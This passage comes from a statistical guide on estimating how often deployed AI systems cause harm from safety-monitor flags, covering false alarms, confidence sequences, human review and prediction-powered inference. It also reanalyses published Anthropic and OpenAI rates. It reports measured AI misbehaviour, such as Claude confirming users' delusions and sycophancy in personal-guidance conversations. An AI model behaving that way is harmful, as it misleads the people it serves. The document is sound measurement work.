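The operator can also resample by user. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time, which preserves the dependence within each group. Resampling works well with many flagged users but badly with few. If the batch has no flags, every resample also has none, and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against normal-approximation intervals for small grouped samples, and uses a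 model in which each group has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. When flags are rare, resampling is better for checking whether they cluster by user than for computing the final interval.

### Tuning the threshold and looking repeatedly

An operator's choices can invalidate an interval even if the monitor and the traffic behave perfectly. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a monitor's prompt on the same 10,000 harmless outputs and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms. If every version has a true average of 3 false alarms and their errors are independent, the chosen version will have only 0.7 on average in this test. If the team then assumes a background of 1, its interval will exclude zero whenever there are 3 or more live flags, which happens in 58% of batches even when the system is harmless.

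Choosing the threshold after seeing the live flags is worse, because the team could keep adjusting it until the count looks reassuring. Alfano and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing their thresholds on one set of sessions and measuring false alarms on others.

Checking a growing count repeatedly causes a similar error. Suppose an operator checks the running total after every 3,333 outputs, when the expected number of false alarms is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The 90% interval excludes zero once the total reaches 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 flags respectively. For a harmless system, the chance that the interval excludes zero is 6.8% at the fifth check alone, but 16.5% at one or more of the five checks. An operator who stops at the first such result therefore reports harm far too often. An operator who keeps sampling until the upper end of the interval drops below a target will too often report that the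 harm rate is below the target when it isn't.

The more often a significance test is repeated, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Li tried the common industry practice of rerunning a test with a 5% error rate after every new observation, and got a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

If the operator plans to look at the data only a few times, they can divide the permitted error among the looks. Five 98% intervals, one per look, have at least a 90% chance of all containing the true value.

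### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the operator check the estimate after every output and stop at any time, without planning the checks in advance. It is a series of intervals, one after each output, with at least a 90% chance that they all contain the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives general methods for constructing these sequences and shows that the intervals keep narrowing as data accumulate, almost as fast as ordinary intervals.

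General formulas for the margin of error can give too wide a margin when flags are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that depends only on the number of outputs and the confidence level. For 10,000 outputs at 90% confidence, the margin is 168 flags on each side, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, derive a sequence for Poisson counts, with crash reports and customer-support calls in mind. In its simplest version, the operator tests each possible value L of the expected number of flags so far:

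1. Consider the alternative that flags are really x times as frequent, for every positive x. This makes the observed count n more likely by a factor of xⁿe^(−(x − 1)L).
2. Average this factor over all x, giving each a weight of e^(−x). The result is M = n! e^L / (1 + L)ⁿ⁺¹.
3. Keep L in the 90% interval if M is at most 10.

If L is the true expected count at every look, M always has an average of 1. A theorem Jean Ville published in 1939 then implies that M has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, however often the operator checks. The flag rate may vary during the day because only the expected total matters, but the flags must still be independent.

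For 10 flags, the interval for the expected total is 3.3 to 21.4. Subtracting the background of 3 and converting gives 0.4 to 23.0 harms per 10,000. This is wider than the 3.3 to 16.9 for a single planned look because it must hold no matter when we look.

Subtraction also makes empty intervals possible again. With no flags, the upper limit on the expected total is 3.89, so the interval for the signal is empty if the expected number of false alarms exceeds 3.89.

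The operator can prevent an empty interval by averaging over possible signals instead of over multiples of L. For each signal μ, they divide the probability of the count under every other non-negative signal s by its probability under μ. They then average these ratios, using weights chosen before the first look, and keep μ in the interval if the average is at most 10. The best-fitting signal always stays in the interval, because no other signal makes the count more probable and its average ratio is therefore at most 1. The likelihood ratio gives the same protection in the Feldman-Cousins method.

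Suppose the weights follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 flags per 10,000 outputs. With no flags after 10,000 outputs, the average ratio is e^μ/6. The operator keeps every signal for which e^μ is at most 60, so the upper end is 4.09, or 5.1 harms per 10,000, whatever the background. For 10 flags, the interval is 1.2 to 21.7 harms per 10,000. Other weights would give somewhat different intervals with the same guarantee.

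When flags are common, the operator needs a binomial version. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) covers counts in two or more categories and allows continuous monitoring and stopping at any time.

### Checks before using the interval

1. **Fix the rules first.** Write down the monitor's version and threshold, the unit of counting, the confidence level and the planned looks before counting any live flags.
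2. **Measure f on current traffic.** Use harmless outputs that played no part in tuning the monitor, and measure the main languages and topics separately.
3. **Test again after every update.** Score a fixed labelled set whenever the monitor or the system changes, and at regular intervals in case a provider has changed a model silently.
4. **Look for groups.** Compare the variance of flag counts across users or days with their mean. If the ratio is well above 1, count incidents.
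5. **Try other false-alarm rates.** Recalculate the interval with the lowest and highest plausible f, and take the upper bound from the lowest.
6. **Question a low count.** If a harmless system would rarely produce so few flags, measure f again before publishing the bound.
7. **Use a confidence sequence for a running total.** The ordinary interval is valid only for a single look at a sample size chosen in advance.

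## Reviewing outputs by hand instead of subtracting false alarms

Much of the difficulty so far comes from not knowing which flags are false alarms. An operator can find out by having people read the flagged outputs, and then count only the harmful ones. The operator then has no false alarms to subtract and doesn't need to know f.

### Checking every flag

Suppose the monitor in the running example raises 10 flags, and reviewers confirm that 7 of them are harmful. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the number of confirmed harms follows a Poisson distribution with mean Nπt and no background. The 90% Feldman-Cousins interval for 7 events is then 3.56 to 12.53, compared with 2.63 to 13.50 when we subtracted 3 expected false alarms from the 10 flags. Dividing both intervals by Nt, which is 8,000, gives about 4.5 to 15.7 harms per 10,000 outputs with review and 3.3 to 16.9 with subtraction.

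That is only about a sixth narrower, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of harms. The main benefit is that errors in f no longer matter. If the false-alarm rate drifts, or false alarms arrive in groups, reviewers simply reject more flags in some batches than in others. (Harms that arrive in groups still reduce coverage, so the operator should count those as incidents.)

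For a system that never causes harm, reviewers reject every flag and the interval is always 0 to 2.44, which is equivalent to 0 to 3.1 harms per 10,000. With subtraction, the interval would wrongly exclude zero in 8.4% of batches, and its upper end would average 5.5 per 10,000. Review also resolves the complaint that a monitor with more false alarms can produce a smaller upper bound. Two monitors with the same detection rate and no confirmed harms get the same upper bound, whatever their false-alarm rates.

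The operator has to choose between review and subtraction before counting flags. When there are no flags, the interval's upper end is 1.4 harms per 10,000 with subtraction and 3.1 with review. Picking the lower figure after seeing the count would reduce coverage, just as switching between types of interval does.

### Checking a sample of flags

Suppose a much busier system produces about 3.3 million outputs. At 3 false alarms per 10,000 outputs, the operator expects 1,000 false alarms, but the monitor raises 1,100 flags. Subtraction gives 100 excess flags with a standard error of √1,100, or about 33, even if the operator knows the false-alarm rate f exactly. If f is 10% higher than the operator believes, a harmless system would also produce 1,100 flags on average.

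Reviewers could instead check 200 flags chosen at random. If 100 of the 1,100 are harmful, they will confirm about 18, and multiplying by 1,100/200 gives an estimate of about 100. For n flags, of which reviewers check k and confirm a share q, the standard error is

n √[(1 − k/n) × q(1 − q)/k].

This is the one-group case of a formula that *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses for auditing language models. The factor 1 − k/n shrinks the error as reviewers get closer to checking every flag. Here the standard error is about 20 for the number of harms among these particular flags. To estimate the system's underlying rate, the operator must also allow for chance variation in how many harms occurred, which raises the standard error to about 23.

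| Flags reviewed | Expected number confirmed | Standard error of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 9 | 32 |
| 200 | 18 | 23 |
| 500 | 45 | 14 |
| All 1,100 | 100 | 10 |
| None (subtraction, f known exactly) | – | 33 |

Fewer than 100 reviews are therefore as informative as knowing f exactly. When reviewers confirm only a few flags, the operator should use an exact binomial interval instead of the standard error. If they confirmed none of the 200, for example, the 90% upper bound would be 1.1% of flags, or about 13 of the 1,100.

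Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, consider how online platforms could meet a European Union requirement to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. They call checking a sample of flags "qualitatively difficult but statistically simple". The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to decide what counts as a violation.

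### Cost, speed and privacy

Review usually needs far fewer labels than subtraction. Checking 10 flags takes 10 judgements, whereas the operator who estimated f earlier needed 10,000 outputs known to be harmless and still saw only 3 false alarms. Subtraction takes less labelling if the operator already has a large calibration set and can reuse it for many batches, but reuse requires f to stay the same from batch to batch.

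Subtraction is faster than reviewing by hand, because the operator can calculate a bound as soon as the monitor finishes. Dobi and colleagues report that human labelling at Pinterest took days to weeks, while labelling by a language model takes less than 24 hours and costs about 95% less per label. A team could use subtraction for a daily warning and have people check the flags before it publishes a rate.

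Review also requires someone to read what users and the system wrote. Companies that have promised not to read their customers' conversations, or have deleted the text, can only subtract the expected false alarms. The same is true of outside auditors who receive only the counts. Reading harmful material can also distress reviewers, which is partly why Pinterest reserves human review for targeted checks.

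### Looking for harms the monitor missed

Checking flagged outputs by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find the harmful outputs the monitor missed, so the calculation above still depends on the detection rate t. An operator who doesn't trust the estimate of t can also have people label a random sample of unflagged outputs. The harm rate is then the share of all outputs that are harmful and flagged plus the share that are harmful and unflagged.

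With 7 confirmed harms among 10,000 outputs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of flagged harms is 13.1 per 10,000 outputs. If reviewers also label 1,000 unflagged outputs and find no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unflagged harms is about 30 per 10,000. Adding the two gives an upper bound of 43 per 10,000 on the total rate, with at least 90% confidence. This bound is much looser than 15.7, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about what the monitor can detect.

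Tightening the bound on missed harms takes many labels, because almost all outputs in a random sample are harmless. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 labels. If the system in the running example causes 5 harms per 10,000 outputs and the monitor misses one of them, estimating the rate of missed harms with the same precision would take about 960,000 labels.

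### Sampling by the monitor's score

Many monitors give each output a score and flag those above a threshold. Missed harms are often more common just below the threshold than among outputs with very low scores, so an operator can find more of them by sampling high-scoring outputs more often. To avoid overstating the harm rate, the operator then gives these outputs less weight. If an output has probability pᵢ of being chosen at each of k draws, the estimated number of harms is

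(1/k) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, provided that every output has some chance of selection.

Pinterest samples this way. For three kinds of violation, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many positives in samples of the same size. In a simulation with a violation rate of 0.5%, weighting by score made the intervals about 46% narrower. But weighting by the fourth power of the score made them 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then dominated the estimate.

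Reviewers can also divide outputs into groups by score and sample each group separately. Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each group, then take more labels from large groups and groups that mix harmful and harmless content. In their simulation with news-site comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. When they estimated how common personal attacks were on six Reddit forums, it needed 15% to 42% fewer.

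How much labeling the operator saves depends on how they divide the labels among groups. Choi and colleagues grouped a language model's answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when they took the same number of labels from each group, and 2.5 when they took more from larger groups.

When harm is rare, sampling by score can also give false reassurance. Suppose 1 million unflagged outputs include 100 harms. Of these, 60 are among the 10,000 highest-scoring outputs and 40 are among the other 990,000. The operator labels 1,000 outputs from each group:

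- In the high-scoring group, reviewers find about 6 harms. Each represents 10, so the estimate for this group is about right.
- In the other group, they find nothing 96% of the time, and the operator estimates 60 missed harms instead of 100.
- In most of the remaining cases, they find one harm, which represents 990, and the estimate jumps to about 1,050.

The estimate is correct on average but usually too low. An exact upper bound avoids this false reassurance but is loose. Finding no harm in 1,000 low-scoring outputs gives an upper bound of about 2,280 harms in that group at 90% confidence. A simple random sample of 2,000 with no harms would give an upper bound of about 1,150 for all the unflagged outputs. Sampling by score is therefore good for finding and studying harms, but it can loosen a guaranteed upper bound.

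In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of fraud among 142,404 real card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. With about 3,560 labels, three methods that used a model's predictions to choose which payments to label produced 95% intervals that contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the fraudulent payments a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of these 39 produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

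### Prediction-powered inference

An operator can also combine a small random sample of labelled outputs with the monitor's verdicts on a much larger number. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction on the unlabelled data and correct it by the average error on the labelled data. A similar estimator has long existed in survey sampling. For a monitor, the formula is

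estimated harm rate = flagged share of live outputs − (false alarms − misses)/m,

where the operator counts the false alarms and misses among m labelled outputs. Suppose the monitor flags 10 of 10,000 live outputs, and a labelled sample of 2,000 contains one false alarm and no misses. The estimate is 10 − 5, or 5 harms per 10,000.

This method doesn't require separate estimates of f and t, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of the same stream. An operator can't add a collection of known harms to the labelled set, as the Rogan–Gladen correction allows. When harm is rare, the standard error is approximately

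√{[f + π(1 − t)]/m + [f + πt]/N}.

With unlimited live outputs, the second term disappears. Labels alone have a standard error of about √(π/m), so adding the monitor's verdicts helps only if f is less than πt, which means that more than half of the flags must be real harms. *PPI++* (2023) overcomes this limitation by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the predictions:

estimated harm rate = harmful share of labelled outputs + λ × (flagged share of live outputs − flagged share of labelled outputs).

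Setting the weight λ to 0 leaves the monitor out of the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. With unlimited live outputs and rare harm, the best weight is about the share of flags that are real harms, which is 4/7 in the running example at 5 harms per 10,000.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, for large random samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the version with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. In simulations with 2,000 outputs, of which they labelled 1% to 10%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those from PPI++. On human votes between pairs of chatbots, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide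 with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The narrower PPI++ intervals still had close to 90% coverage.

However, the simulated rates ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and the chatbots' win rates were close to one half. The lowest simulated rate is 200 times the 5 harms per 10,000 in the running example. The judges were also correct only 60% to 80% of the time on each class, which particularly widens the Rogan–Gladen intervals. Applying Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the running example, with 2,000 random labels and unlimited live outputs, gives much smaller differences:

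| Method | Standard error, harms per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.4 |
| Labels alone | 5.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 3.7 |

None of these is precise enough to measure a rate of 5. Checking the 7 flags expected in a single batch gives a standard error of 2.5 if the operator knows that t is 80%. Reviewing 7 flagged outputs can therefore give a more precise estimate than reviewing 2,000 random ones, but only if the operator has good evidence about the detection rate.

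Choi and colleagues also found that calibrating a judge often doesn't save human labels. Among 56 pairings of a model and a judge on a multiple-choice benchmark, only 6 needed fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to measure the model's accuracy directly. Because running the judge also costs money, calibration was cheaper in those 6 only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

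The usual prediction-powered intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which fails when errors are rare. In the running example, there is a 45% chance that a random sample of 2,000 outputs contains no false alarms and no misses. The method then applies no correction, as if the monitor were perfect. With a million live outputs, the resulting 90% interval would typically be about 6.6 to 7.4 harms per 10,000, when the true rate is 5. The intervals therefore contain the true rate at most 55% of the time.

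Tuning the monitor on the same labels causes a similar problem. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation that fitted the predictor to the same 50 labels used for the correction. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. Fitting and correcting on different parts of the labelled data restored most of the lost coverage.

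### When reviewers make mistakes

Chen et al. and Lee et al. treat human labels as correct, but reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly confirm a share r of false alarms and correctly confirm a share c of flagged harms. If the monitor alone has a false-alarm rate of f and a detection rate of t, the monitor and reviewers together have rates of fr and tc. Some false alarms are therefore still counted as harms, though fewer than without review.

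Reviewer errors have only a slight effect in the running example. If reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of false alarms, the background is 0.3 instead of 3, and the interval for 7 confirmed harms moves from 3.56–12.53 to 3.26–12.23. If they also reject 5% of real harms, the combined detection rate falls from 80% to 76%, which raises both ends of the harm-rate interval by about 5%.

Reviewer error matters much more when most flags are false. In the high-volume case, wrongly confirming 5% of the 1,000 false alarms would add 50 harms to an estimate of 100. This error is more than twice the standard error from reviewing 200 flags, and reviewing more flags wouldn't remove it.

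The operator has to measure r on outputs that the monitor wrongly flagged, because these are harder to judge than ordinary harmless ones. At Pinterest, the labelling model's false positives are usually borderline content. The operator can measure r by mixing known false alarms into the review queue without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers wrongly confirm none of 100, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3%. An r that high would wrongly add up to 0.09 harms to the count in the running example, which hardly matters, but up to 30 in the high-volume case.

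Having three people review each flag and taking the majority verdict can reduce the number of false alarms counted as harms. If each reviewer independently confirms 5% of false alarms by mistake, the majority confirms only 0.7%, which would add about 7 harms to the high-volume estimate instead of 50. The improvement is smaller if all three misjudge the same borderline outputs, so the operator should measure r for the majority verdict directly.

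## What false alarms could do to two published harm rates

When a company can't review its flags by hand, readers see only the share of conversations its monitor flagged, and have to judge how much of that share could be false alarms. Two widely reported figures, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, are low enough that false alarms could make up a significant part of them.

### Anthropic's rate of distorted beliefs

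In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might lead users to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that go against their values. They call the first of these "reality distortion potential". A conversation is severe on this scale if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion that intelligence agencies are following them. The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

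They took 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and classified them in two stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or 7.35%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated those it kept as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. For reality distortion, the larger model rated 0.076% of the original conversations as severe. That is about 1,140 conversations, or 1 in 1,300.

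The paper gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard type of interval for proportions. They depend only on the number of conversations and the number flagged, so they reflect only sampling error. For the 0.076% figure, the margin is about 0.004 percentage points on each side. But a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would produce 300 false flags in a sample this size, about nine times the standard error of the number flagged, which is 34.

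The table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction at several false-alarm rates, where f is the rate for both stages combined. The last column uses Sharma and colleagues' example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| False-alarm rate | Corrected rate if the classifiers miss nothing | Corrected rate if they catch 80% | Severe conversations a day if they miss nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076% | 0.095% | 76,000 |
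| 0.02% | 0.056% | 0.070% | 56,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.026% | 0.033% | 26,000 |
| 0.076% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

#### What the validation shows

Sharma and colleagues tested Opus's ratings on 50 conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by submitting feedback. They included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe, since a random sample would have contained almost none. One person rated each conversation on seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

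The ratings are therefore broadly sensible, but the paper doesn't report how often Opus wrongly rates a conversation as severe. Fifty conversations would be too few to measure this anyway. Even with no such errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6% on the false-alarm rate, nearly 80 times the published harm rate.

Even a rating that is off by only one level can be a false alarm, as when Opus rates a moderate conversation as severe. Anthropic's summary of the study puts the moderate rate for reality distortion at about 1 in 245, or 0.41%, which is more than five times the severe rate. If this figure is right, and Opus rates 10% of moderate conversations as severe and 10% of severe ones as moderate, the moderate conversations would add 0.041 percentage points to the severe rate. The true severe rate would then be about 0.039%, roughly half the published figure.

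The line between moderate and severe is partly a matter of judgement. In the instructions for Opus, for example, a conversation is moderate if a user thinks a neighbour is spying through their television and Claude replies that this is "absolutely possible". It is severe if a user plans to invest their life savings using moon phases to predict Bitcoin prices and Claude is impressed by the claimed accuracy. Reasonable people could disagree about cases like these, and a test with one labeller can't measure how often they would.

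Sharma and colleagues tested the screening stage on 5,000 feedback conversations. Haiku kept 88% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. This measures how often the two models agree, and a human might have judged some of the conversations differently. Screening probably also reduces false alarms, since Opus can't wrongly flag a conversation it never receives. The researchers suggest this but did not measure it.

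#### How many labels would be enough

To rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 0.076% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,950 labelled harmless conversations with no false alarms among them (3 divided by 0.00076). They might well need more, because if the true rate were 0.02%, a sample of that size would contain at least one false alarm 55% of the time.

The two-stage design allows a smaller test. The 1,140 severe ratings are 1.03% of the conversations that passed screening, so false alarms could explain them all only if Opus wrongly rated about 1% of screened conversations as severe. Testing Opus on about 290 harmless conversations, chosen at random from those that passed screening, would rule this out if it rated none of them severe. If it rated none of about 1,160 such conversations severe, that would show that false alarms make up less than a quarter of the severe ratings.

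Anthropic could do this with feedback conversations, which its researchers have permission to read. Haiku passed 21.6% of these, compared with 7.35% of ordinary traffic, so the false-alarm rate across all feedback conversations could be about three times too high for ordinary ones. The researchers should instead measure the rate among feedback conversations that pass screening and multiply it by 7.35%. The result would still be wrong if ordinary conversations that pass screening are easier or harder to judge than feedback conversations that pass.

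#### Could false alarms explain the whole rate?

When Anthropic announced the study, one reader objected that false positives alone might exceed such a low rate. The reader expected to misjudge more than 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as manipulative.

False alarms could account for the whole rate. The share of conversations that a monitor flags includes every false alarm, so, apart from chance, the false-alarm rate on that traffic can't be higher than that share. For severe reality distortion, the false-alarm rate is at most about 0.08%. Opus is therefore more cautious about severe ratings than the reader expected.

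The other scales suggest that the false-alarm rate may be lower still. Opus rated only 1 in 6,000 conversations, or 0.017%, as severe for distorted actions, so its false-alarm rate on that scale can't be much above 0.017%. If its false-alarm rate for distorted beliefs were also no more than 0.017%, the corrected rate would be at least 0.059%. This is only weak evidence, because each scale has its own instructions and borderline cases.

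There is also direct evidence of false alarms on the scale meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them. In the second most common type among 539 flagged conversations, users instead placed themselves above Claude, for example by making it call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limitations and caution that their approach "should not be interpreted as providing high-precision estimates".

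#### Why some of the figures may be too low

Sharma and colleagues describe two of their other figures as likely lower bounds, because users may act on bad advice without realising it, or regret it without returning to tell Claude. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their values in 0.018%.

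Their argument is about misses, and false alarms push the figures the other way. The flagged share is below the true rate only if the classifier misses more cases than it wrongly flags:

f(1 − π) < π(1 − t).

For example, if the classifier catches half of all users who adopt false beliefs, the 0.048% figure is too low only when the false-alarm rate is below 0.024%, or about 1 in 4,200.

The researchers argue that false alarms should be rare here, because they found a handful of genuine examples by scanning feedback conversations, and an error-prone classifier would have flagged many spurious ones too. This is sound in principle, but the paper doesn't report how many conversations were scanned or how many detections were spurious. The researchers also adjusted the classifier's instructions until its results on these examples matched their own judgement, so it may perform better on them than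 on new conversations.

### OpenAI's rate of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. These figures measure users' distress, not harmful outputs, since a user can show signs of mania and still receive an appropriate reply. A false alarm here is a flag on a message or user without such signs.

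OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's estimate for messages is also 1 in 10,000. In the announcement, it doesn't give the system's false-alarm rate or say whether it corrected the estimates for false positives.

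The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This agreement rate does not measure how accurately the system detects users in distress.

#### How false alarms add up for each user

A user who sends many messages gives the monitor many chances to make a mistake. If the monitor wrongly flags each message with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in k messages is

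1 − (1 − f)ᵏ ≈ kf.

Suppose that f is 1 in 100,000 and that one flagged message is enough to count a user as showing signs of distress. OpenAI doesn't specify its rule for counting users.

| Messages a week | Chance that a user without signs of distress is counted |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.007% |
| 70 | 0.07% |
| 700 | 0.70% |

If every user sent 70 messages a week, these false alarms alone would produce OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of users. But they would make up only 0.001% of messages, which is a tenth of the published figure of 0.01%. The other nine tenths would have to come from a very small group of users with dozens of flagged messages each.

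A less extreme case is more consistent with both figures. If f is 1 in 200,000, false alarms account for half of the flagged users, and the other half average 19 flagged messages each. The published rate for users could therefore be twice the true rate, even though 95% of the flagged messages are genuine.

False alarms would inflate the rate less if they were concentrated among fewer users. If each wrongly flagged user had five false alarms, an f of 1 in 100,000 would wrongly flag only 0.014% of users. OpenAI could also require two flagged messages before counting a user. With independent errors, the chance of two false alarms in 70 messages is about 1 in 4 million. But this rule would miss anyone who showed signs only once, and it would help little if the monitor tends to make repeated mistakes on the same person. The most reliable check would be to label a random sample of users' full weeks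 of messages and measure the false-alarm rate per user directly.

The uncertainty grows when people convert such rates into headcounts. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the 0.07% figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and reported 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania. A false-alarm rate of 0.02% per user would account for 160,000 of them.

### What a constant background does to trends

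Companies often use these measurements to compare two periods or two models. If the false-alarm and detection rates stay the same, the flagged share is f + π₁(t − f) in the first period and f + π₂(t − f) in the second. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in flagged share = (π₂ − π₁)(t − f).

Constant false alarms add the same amount, f, to both harm rates. Subtracting one rate from the other removes f, so the false alarms can't create a rise or hide a fall. However, they do move the ratio of the two rates closer to 1.

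OpenAI published newer rates in June 2026 for ChatGPT's outputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to grade replies from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of disallowed replies about mental health rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000. The researchers note that their graders may be imperfect, but don't give false-alarm rates. The table shows what several constant background rates of false alarms would imply if the grader caught every disallowed reply.

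| False alarms per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, corrected | GPT-5.4, corrected | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The increase is 1.7 per 100,000 in every row, but depending on the false alarm rate, the new model could be 50% worse or more than four times as bad. False alarms also make improvements look smaller in percentage terms. Disallowed replies about self-harm fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, a drop of 26%, but with 3 false alarms per 100,000 the true drop would be 65%.

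A low rate in one period can also put an upper limit on the share of another period's rate that comes from false alarms. The rate of disallowed replies about extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000. If f stayed the same, then apart from chance, false alarms can account for only about 0.8 of the 4.6, so most of the later figure is real.

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast such rates before a model's release, and they measured success mainly by the ratio between forecast and actual rates. The same graders produced both rates, so shared false alarms would make the forecasts look more accurate. Suppose the forecast is 1 per 100,000 and the true rate is 4. With 5 false alarms per 100,000, the measured rates would be 6 and 9, and the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports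 a median error of a factor of 1.5. The true errors may be no larger, but readers can't check without the graders' false-alarm rates.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. If the false-alarm rate stayed constant, these figures would also understate the improvement. However, OpenAI used the same written standards to train the model and to measure the improvement. The model may have learned to avoid the failures that graders recognise more than those they miss, which would lower t and exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI also warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing.

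The false-alarm rate may have changed in Anthropic's data too. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 feedback conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that moderate or severe ratings became more common. They used the same classifiers throughout, so an update to the monitor can't explain the rise. But the false-alarm rate may have changed with newer Claude models, and different users may have started to submit feedback. Ratings also rose within the highest-risk topics, which suggests that a shift between topics doesn't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not identify the cause.

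False alarms matter much less when the behaviour is common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. If the grader had a false-alarm rate of 2% and missed nothing, the true rates would still be about 7% and 23.5%. That 2% is 26 times the published rate of severe reality distortion. Anthropic acknowledges that its graders may miscategorise conversations, and its researchers checked only a small subset by hand.

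### What a publisher should report

A company can let others calculate a bound without revealing any user's text. It should publish:

1. The number of outputs checked and the number flagged, before any correction, and whether the headline rate already has false alarms subtracted.
2. The number of harmless outputs that people labelled, and how many of them the monitor flagged at the severity level in the headline.
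3. The number of harmful outputs that people labelled, and how many the monitor caught at that level.
4. How the company chose the labelled outputs, how many people judged each one, and how often they disagreed.
5. The number of outputs that passed each stage, if the monitor has more than one.
6. The unit of counting. For a rate per user, this includes how many flags it takes to count someone and how many messages users typically send.
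7. Any change to the monitor, its instructions or its threshold between the periods compared.
8. The number of flags that people reviewed, if any, and how many they confirmed.

Sharma and colleagues have published the first and fifth items for the reality distortion figure. Readers could bound the false alarms if they also knew how many harmless conversations people labelled after screening and how many of those Opus rated severe.
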